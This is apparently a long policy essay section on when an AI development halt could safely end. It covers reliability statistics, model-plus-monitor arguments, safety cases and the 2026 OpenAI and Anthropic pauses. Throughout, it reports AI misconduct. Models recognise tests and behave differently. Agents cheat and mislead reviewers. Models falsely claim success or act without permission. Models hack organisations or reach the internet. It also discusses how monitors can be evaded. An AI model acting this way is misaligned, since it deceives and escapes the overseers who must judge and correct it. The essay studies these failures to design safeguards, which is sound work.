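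Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining ones show up more and more rarely. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers fixed one fault after another. They estimated that one program would have needed 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and that finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer knows nothing else about the system and has watched it run cleanly for a time t₀, the chance that it runs cleanly for a further time t is

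t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one clean year, the chance of another is therefore only 50%. This observer would need about 276 clean years to accept a restart with a 3.5% risk of failure over the next ten years. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence would need fewer, but would be relying mostly on those reasons.

The best-known modern estimate concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough for a few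 million miles to be informative, so a company could learn how often its cars have minor crashes much sooner than how often they kill people.

These results do not rule out every claim of high reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure high reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli's formula allows one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would support the one-in-a-billion claim. An emergency shutdown mechanism for a data centre might qualify, but a general-purpose model would not.

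In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

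### Sharing the claim between a model and a monitor

One way around the limit is to require less of any single component. Under UK guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed better protection had to add a separate mechanism.

A developer could similarly pair a model with a monitor. If each failed once in 1,000 trials, and their failures were independent, both would fail at once in one trial in a million. The developer could support each failure rate with 3,000 trials, instead of running 3 million on the combined system. But if the monitor missed one in ten of the model's failures, the combined failure rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

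Software engineers have tested the assumption that failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, which then processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail where another has failed. AI monitors have the same weakness if developers train them on similar data to the models they watch. A model could also try to evade its monitor by looking for cases the monitor handles badly. A review body should therefore test the model and monitor together and accept a more modest safety claim than independence would support.

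### Trials that count for less than one

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same flaws. Suppose a test consists of 100 tasks, each reworded 30 times, and the model handles all versions of a task alike. The developer then has only 100 independent results from 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% rather than 0.1%. Likewise, a record of ten million office conversations could provide almost no evidence of how a model behaves when it runs a laboratory.

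A clean record is also weaker evidence when failures go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for events, how many patients they studied and for how long. If monitors catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3 / (d × n). With monitors that catch 30% of failures, claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 10,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If a developer's monitors depend on reading models' written reasoning, and that reasoning gets harder to read with each new model, the same number of clean trials supports a weaker claim each time.

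### Relying on an older model's record

The model a developer wants to train after a halt will not be the one with the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between software products, so they can't calculate how much of one product's record carries over to another. They do give a formula for an optimistic case, in which each new product has the same unknown chance of success as the last. After n successes in a row, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another at

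(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If a developer's last five models were safe, the chance that the next one is unsafe would be one in seven. Bringing it down to 3.5% would take 27 safe models in a row. The real chance is probably higher, because developers change each generation to make it more capable.

In some kinds of engineering, engineers improve a trusted design one part at a time, leaving each new version in use long enough to build up a record before they change another part. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Some large software systems reached a point where another fix was as likely to make them worse as better. Training changes many of a model's weights at once, so a developer can rarely argue that only one part is new.

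The harm from a failure also rises with capability. Suppose a new model could do 1,000 times as much damage in one failure as its predecessor. To keep the expected damage per task the same, its failure rate would have to be 1,000 times lower, and supporting that claim would take 3 million trials without a failure, up from 3,000. The older model may also have a perfect record on some dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, only because it lacked the ability.

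### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model raises a problem that testing aircraft software does not, because the model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. All 12 models did much better than that, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each company's family of closed models the newest scored highest. The exact figures depend on the questions asked and on which model wrote the transcripts.

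Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own), found Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing this in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, since a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

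Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that adding or deleting reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal awareness of being tested rather than their written reasoning. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' unprompted remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

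Given the mixed findings, a review body could not safely rely on test records, because it would not know which kind of model it had. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and always behaves well when it does. Only a fifth of its trials are informative, so supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 15,000 trials instead of 3,000. If the model always recognises the tests that matter most, no number of trials is enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

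Awareness can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it believes it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. This would make a test record understate the model's safety, and it would be dangerous if the model mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Access to a model's internals may help when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A review body could require developers to repeat part of every test with such an adjustment, though nobody has shown that it works as well on test awareness that arises naturally. Records from real use avoid much of this problem,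 but any failures could harm the people using the model or others affected by it.

### Building a record during a halt

A halt stops anyone from building a record of safe operation with more powerful models. If lifting a compute cap requires such a record above the cap, then without an exception nobody can meet the condition, and the halt becomes permanent by accident.

A drafter could instead accept records of safe operation from the weaker models that remain legal. Finke expects an international agreement to leave systems at least as powerful as today's in use, so incidents would still provide information. But Finke considers an absence of incidents only weak evidence for relaxing the limits, because it is far from clear that safety under the limits would continue without them.

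A serious incident is stronger evidence about whether lifting the cap is safe than a year without one. Suppose a review body thinks lifting the cap is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Suppose also that the permitted models have a 95% chance of a year without serious incidents if lifting the cap is safe, and an 80% chance if it is unsafe, because weaker models rarely reveal the danger. A year without serious incidents then lowers the probability that lifting the cap is unsafe from 50% to 46%, while a year with one raises it to 80%.

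The record of permitted models is more useful for judging the controls around them than for judging stronger models. Finke suggests that governments could assess the misuse and proliferation controls in MIRI's draft treaty by how well those controls prevent incidents with current technology. The same inspectors and reporting rules would probably remain after a restart, so their record is a better guide to later performance than a model's record, although stronger models would place greater demands on them.

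### What resets the clock

After agents accessed real computer systems without authorisation in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work and set their own terms for restarting it. A condition requiring an incident-free period would have to specify in advance which events end that period, and for which developers.

The record should include incidents during tests if they affect systems outside the test environment. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a record limited to public use would omit it. Failures that stay inside a test's simulation need not count against the developer, because tests are meant to find them.

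After an incident, the developer will usually retrain the model or change its safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only a long period without failures can show that it did not. The clean period should therefore start from the last significant change. The table lists ways a drafter might treat different events.

| Event | Effect on the record |
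|---|---|
| The model enters a real system without authorisation, during a test or in use | The count returns to zero for that model and all versions derived from it |
| The developer retrains the model | The new version starts at zero, and earlier failures stay on file |
| A similar model at another company has a serious incident | The count stops until the developer shows that its own model lacks the fault |
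| A user deliberately directs the model to do harm | The incident counts against misuse controls, and against alignment only if the model exceeded its instructions |

Resetting the count after a failure is not enough, because unlimited attempts weaken this test just as they weaken an audit. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would complete 3,000 in a row without failure after about 19,000 trials on average. The review body should limit the number of attempts or count every failure. With one failure on file, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 trials. The body must also set the test's length in advance. If a developer could extend a 3,000-trial test after one failure, a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would have a nearly 8% chance of passing, up from 5%.

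Finke warns that opponents could stage incidents to prolong a halt, which is a reason to investigate an incident before resetting the count. Developers have an incentive to hide incidents, and they can act on it more easily because they control the logs and can look less hard for problems. A drafter could make the penalty for concealing an incident much heavier than the penalty for having one, and have outside inspectors keep the count.

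## Requiring more capable researchers before restarting

The usefulness of a proof, an internal inspection or a record of safe operation depends on how well people can judge it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that anyone alive could judge well enough to approve a superintelligence. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for shutting down frontier development, and the book's website suggests using the halt to make people smarter. A resumption condition based on this idea could prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until more capable researchers exist.

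### The case for waiting

The argument rests on the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, meaning the first time a mistake would be fatal to humanity. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that the problem may be solvable for people with 100 years and unlimited retries. But he notes that researchers used a poor design of artificial neuron for decades before adopting a simple better one, and he expects the first superintelligence to rely on equally immature methods. Critics reply that developers get many non-critical attempts with weaker systems, though the lessons may not carry over to much stronger ones.

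The next premise is that researchers cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, compares these researchers to alchemists, who were convinced they were close to turning lead into gold. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that people in the field have failed to recognise bad plans even with years to think and nobody trying to deceive them. Its main examples are plans from prominent figures, such as Elon Musk's "truth-seeking" AI. These examples are weak evidence about specialists, who did not necessarily approve of those plans.

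A reviewer would need to be very accurate. Suppose 5% of proposals would work, and a reviewer approves 90% of those and 10% of the flawed ones. Only 32% of the approved proposals would work. To raise that to 96.5%, the reviewer could approve at most about one in 580 flawed proposals. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to reject about 1,700 flawed proposals without a mistake to demonstrate this, but nobody has a collection of proposals known to fail for superintelligence.

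Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. They are very unsure whether enhancing human intelligence would work, and want governments to explore other options too. They would also work with people who support a halt but oppose enhancement, so a treaty that required enhancement would go further than they do.

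### How much embryo selection could add

In embryo selection, doctors fertilise several eggs, test each embryo's DNA and implant the one with the highest polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

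That requires a score that explains about half the variation in IQ across the population. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3%. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and found that the average gain roughly followed

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n),

where σ is the standard deviation of IQ (15 points), r² is the share of variation that the score explains, and n is the number of embryos. Quadrupling r² doubles the gain, but going from 10 embryos to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.7.

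Two other estimates are meant as upper limits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis on gwern.net, uses all the variation that common genetic variants could explain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a later essay, assumes the best predictor that large genetic studies could produce.

| Estimate | Embryos | Variation explained | Average gain in IQ points |
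|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | About 50% | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 10 | 33% | 9 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 10 | Best achievable | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | 4.3% | 3 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 (a typical cycle) | 4.3% | 2.5 |

Parents would often get less because some embryos do not survive storage or implantation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounts for such losses and estimates a feasible gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points with 2016 scores. Individual results would also vary widely. In an optimistic example from Karavani and colleagues, a selected child of average parents has an expected IQ of 106 but a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

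The medical evidence is still thin. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and says most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, warns that polygenic scores work less well among relatives than in the general population, and the embryos are all siblings.

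If every child gained 2.5 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 to 2.3 per 1,000. That would produce more very able researchers, but probably few who are more able than today's best.

### Routes with larger effects

Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations of selection into a short time. In the laboratory, scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* gives a theoretical gain of several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016–17 that the technique was more than ten years away and might take decades.

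Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain in intelligence doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has. But each edit adds little, and scientists usually don't know which variants cause higher intelligence and which are only correlated with it. According to the same analysis, making more than a few edits was impractical, partly because edits can damage cells, and synthesizing a whole genome was at least 15 years away.

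Brain interfaces, which connect neurons to a computer, would work on adults, so there would be no need to wait for children to grow up. So far, they have mainly helped people with paralysis move a cursor or communicate, which is very different from improving scientific judgment.

Brain emulation would run a detailed copy of someone's brain as software. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) names only brain emulation and iterated selection as routes that might raise intelligence enough to matter for AI. A copy of an experienced researcher could start work at once. But the review body would need assurance that the copy had kept the original person's values, which is similar to the problem it already has with AI.

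### From a birth cohort to a review panel

The table assumes that researchers finish a doctorate at 27 and then need ten years to build a research record. It counts years from the start of the halt and uses 15 years as a placeholder for the wait for better technology.

| Stage | Selection available now | Iterated selection after 15 years | The same, with a trial generation first |
|---|---|---|---|
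| Research cohort born | 1 | 16 | 35 |
| Doctorates | 28 | 43 | 62 |
| Ten-year record | 38 | 53 | 72 |

In the last column, regulators wait until the first children turn 18 before allowing a larger cohort. That caution seems reasonable for an untested way of making people. The left column is faster but offers only the small gains of ordinary selection. In every column, the new researchers may still need years or decades to solve alignment.

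Whether it is worth waiting for more capable researchers depends on what today's researchers could achieve. Under the earlier stopping rule, if each year of delay loses 0.5% of the value of success, 83% remains after 38 years. If more capable researchers then cut the risk of catastrophe to 3.5%, waiting scores 0.80, the same as restarting immediately at a 20% risk. If today's researchers could halve that 20% every five years, restarting after 12.6 years would score 0.91, and waiting for a new cohort would be a mistake. But for someone who puts the current risk at 95% and expects today's researchers to make no progress, waiting would score 0.80 and restarting immediately 0.05. Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to that position.

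### What smarter judges could not settle

A requirement for more capable researchers applies to the people who judge whether AI systems are safe. Meeting it would not change the systems, so it cannot show that any of them is safe. The new researchers might examine the evidence and conclude that nobody should restart. If they approved a system, the governments in charge of the halt would have to rely on an argument that their own advisers might not be able to follow.

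There is also no evidence that a higher IQ would produce correct judgments about superintelligence. Polygenic scores for IQ predict performance on tests with known answers. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people who notice their own errors and abandon favourite theories, which is a different ability. Even Einstein, their example of someone who got the right answer from little evidence, spent decades resisting the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics.

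Enhanced people would also have aims of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly smarter humans to share other people's emotions and social motives. They consider the remaining risk manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, though they accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable. Adults with brain interfaces could meet the first two conditions more easily than embryos, whose character nobody can know in advance. In 2013, MIRI was unsure whether iterated selection would help at all, because smarter people might speed up AI more than alignment. A halt would reduce that danger only while it held, and enhanced people might be better at evading it.

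The ethical objections apply even if the plan works. Karavani and colleagues recall the "abhorrent history" of the eugenics movement and report that most ethicists are deeply troubled by selecting for intelligence. Children conceived to help end a halt could not consent to that role and might not want it when they grew up. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies warn that the screening isn't ready for fertility clinics. A treaty that depended on it would pressure doctors to ignore that advice.

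### Having AI systems do the research

If AI systems could do alignment research, nobody would have to wait for a new generation of researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 shared results and spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

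The agents tried to raise scores on three to five safety benchmarks without a significant loss of general ability. The overall score was a geometric mean, so it was zero if even one benchmark score did not improve. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about an additional benchmark that the researchers used to check whether the improvement carried over. The leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

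Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. Stronger researchers at AI companies might also have done better.

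In another experiment, closer to what a restart would need, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised its data against the same audit.

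Each main experiment trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, which takes at most a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would not require approval or monitoring of training below 10²² FLOP, so its compute limits would allow this kind of work during a halt.

The results are impressive, but they concern problems that people had already identified and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They report confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered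 the agents and confirmed the cheating.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

MIRI's objection still applies, because this approach relies on the systems whose trustworthiness is in question. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers could keep rejecting flawed plans until they received one so complicated that they couldn't find its flaw.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI systems doing it are not secretly working against anyone. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

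Combining sound results can also produce a false conclusion. Suppose a review body thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then receives ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and so amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. AI systems doing research are especially likely to share assumptions when they have the same weights and training data.

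Errors could also accumulate as each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If each assessment had an independent 3.5% chance of approving a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 30%.

Human researchers also share assumptions and make errors, so having people do the research would not avoid these problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing automated researchers on completed projects whose results they have not seen, and on problems whose answers only specialists can check. A review body could give its own members the same tests, whether or not they were enhanced or used AI. It could ask them to predict unpublished results, state their confidence and find errors planted in research papers. Anyone claiming to be right 99% of the time would need about 300 correct answers in a row to support that. Present-day researchers could take such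 a test within months, and if some passed, the case for waiting decades for better judges would be weaker. But the questions would have to concern existing systems, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how well the researchers could judge a superintelligence.

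## Safety cases, and how OpenAI and Anthropic ended or set terms for their 2026 pauses

Even a review body with excellent judges would have to weigh several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the paper, "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

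OpenAI adopted safety cases in autumn 2026, while deciding how to restart work it had paused. Anthropic postponed its next large training run that November. At both companies, the people who wanted to build the next model also decided when it was safe to proceed.

### A small argument tree

A safety case breaks a top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, with evidence for each. It also lists the doubts that remain. An independent reviewer then tries to find flaws in the argument.

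Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for 90 days. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research agreed to assess the four numbered claims below at OpenAI in November 2026. The rest of the tree is illustrative.

- Top claim: during the 90 days, the model will not covertly work against the developer without the developer noticing.
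  - A. The model will not try.
    - A1. Training did not give it an incentive to try.
    - A2. Strong tests do not provoke it into trying.
    - A3. It has not tried during internal use so far.
  - B. If it tries, the developer will notice.
    - B1. Monitors can detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Doubt the author should state |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A review of the training tasks and of the behaviour they rewarded | Reviewers may have missed a flawed task |
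| A2 | Attempts by expert testers to provoke sabotage | The model may have recognised the tests |
| A3 | Logs of earlier use | A successful attempt may have left no obvious trace |
| B1 | Planted sabotage attempts that the monitors had to find | The model may write down less of its reasoning than the one used for the trial |

The top claim holds if either A or B holds. Suppose the evidence for A leaves a 10% chance that the model would try, and the monitors missed 20% of planted attempts. The risk of an unnoticed attempt is then 2%. A challenger might reply that a model able to hide its aims from testers would also be good at hiding them from monitors. If the monitors would miss 60% of that model's attempts, the risk rises to 6%.

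The challenger might also doubt the tree as a whole. If there is a 5% chance that it omits something important, and the risk would then be 50%, the original 2% becomes 4.4%. A review body that accepts at most 3.5% would approve the developer's figure and reject both of the challenger's, even though the challenger disputes none of the test results. All these numbers are invented, but a tree at least lets the two sides see which step they disagree about.

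A safety case is more fragile when every sub-claim has to be true. If it needs five independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Developers can reduce this problem by adding safeguards, any one of which would be enough, provided the same fault would not defeat several of them.

The tree also depends on the stage of development. Before staff first use the model, there are no logs, so claim A3 has no evidence and the case has to rest on the other three. Retraining the model would weaken all four claims, and the author would have to argue them again.

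### Whether the method suits frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries.

That standard is demanding if a review body applies it literally. A long list of passed tests is evidence but not a structured argument, because it does not explain why the results mean a catastrophe is unlikely. An argument that nobody has tried to refute may not be defensible. A safety case for a model used as an office assistant gives little support for letting the same model run a laboratory, because the context is different.

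A more basic difficulty is that AI developers, unlike aircraft engineers, have no long history of failures to draw on. They could complete an argument tree and still omit the way the next model fails. The completed tree might then make reviewers more confident than the evidence warrants.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to reach the standard of nuclear plants, where redundant systems stop one person's error from causing a disaster. He blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led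 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, a written safety case would help only when staff had enough time to find its faults and managers were willing to act on them.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Some AI companies had set conditions for halting well before 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early safety policies under which developers would stop development and deployment if their safeguards could not manage the risks. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

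Anthropic removed its version of this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the decision to pause now depended on rivals' positions as well as the state of the safeguards, a company in a close race could continue with safeguards it considered inadequate.

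Competition is a real problem for a company that stops alone, and a pledge it would not keep is of little use. But after the change, outsiders cannot use Anthropic's policy to predict when it will pause. The pauses later that year depended heavily on its managers' judgment at the time.

### The summer pauses

OpenAI's first pause of the summer concerned a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve alignment on long tasks. This was a sensible response, though tests based on known failures may miss new kinds.

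After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives scores that shape its later behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. It had decided that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks.

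OpenAI set a different condition for its largest planned run, which it would hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment". According to the company's later post *Path to Astra*, the run began on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the condition.

Of OpenAI's restart conditions in 2026, this one came closest to requiring alignment assurance. But it called for "more evidence" without specifying how much, so one additional favourable test would satisfy it. The smaller runs could also have missed problems that appear only at a larger scale. OpenAI judged the results itself. METR published an investigation two days before the run began, but it covered the Hugging Face breach, not the evidence for restarting.

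Anthropic also paused work that summer. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Because Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work, it could restart them one at a time, much as NIH let some classes of experiment resume before others.

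Stopping training is not always enough to undo a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic once had to return its Mythos model to an earlier point in training because of a serious alignment error. Conditions for restarting should therefore specify both when the developer may resume training and from which version of the model.

### The September pause and OpenAI's guidelines

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had intended to block. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Some news reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, misdate the incident to 2 September, which would make the 11-day pause seem to have lasted 29 days.

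The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This left OpenAI to judge whether it had met its own condition. The guidelines it published eight days into the pause are much more specific.

They require a written safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the case has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. For alignment, staff review training data and look for flawed tasks that would let a model score highly by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For containment, they keep testing the barriers around the model and store tamper-proof records of what it does.

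Another staff member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

Individual vetoes make it harder to approve a bad case. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they judge independently, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they rely on the same briefing and notice the same things, all three miss it 30% of the time. The dissenting report could help by giving the reviewers information that the training team did not select. Vetoes also block more sound cases. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound cases, together they block 27% of them.

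During a run, monitors raise alerts, and staff have a set time to acknowledge the urgent ones. If nobody does, the run pauses automatically. This is a useful default for any resumption condition because it pauses a dangerous run even if staff are absent or too busy to respond, but it does not help if the monitors fail to raise an alert. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security weakness, undermines the safety case.

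The senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI has to investigate the cause, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks full adoption would be a large improvement but not an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise, a developer with good barriers could have a clean record and a badly misaligned model.

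### A release stopped on alignment grounds

OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it published the guidelines. According to Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

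OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused, and it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The decision stopped a product but left OpenAI free to continue the research behind it. It still shows that a company with strong commercial reasons to release a model can hold it back because of alignment tests.

In its stated reasons, OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor. Testers can easily verify such a comparison by running both models on the same tasks, but it is a weak basis for lifting a halt because the predecessor may not have been safe enough either. The harm from a failure also rises with capability, so a developer could meet a "no worse than before" condition every time while the total risk grew.

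### What the restart of 1 October rested on

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most outsiders therefore had no chance to object before the restart.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The company also improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. IT之家 reports that its shutdown system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

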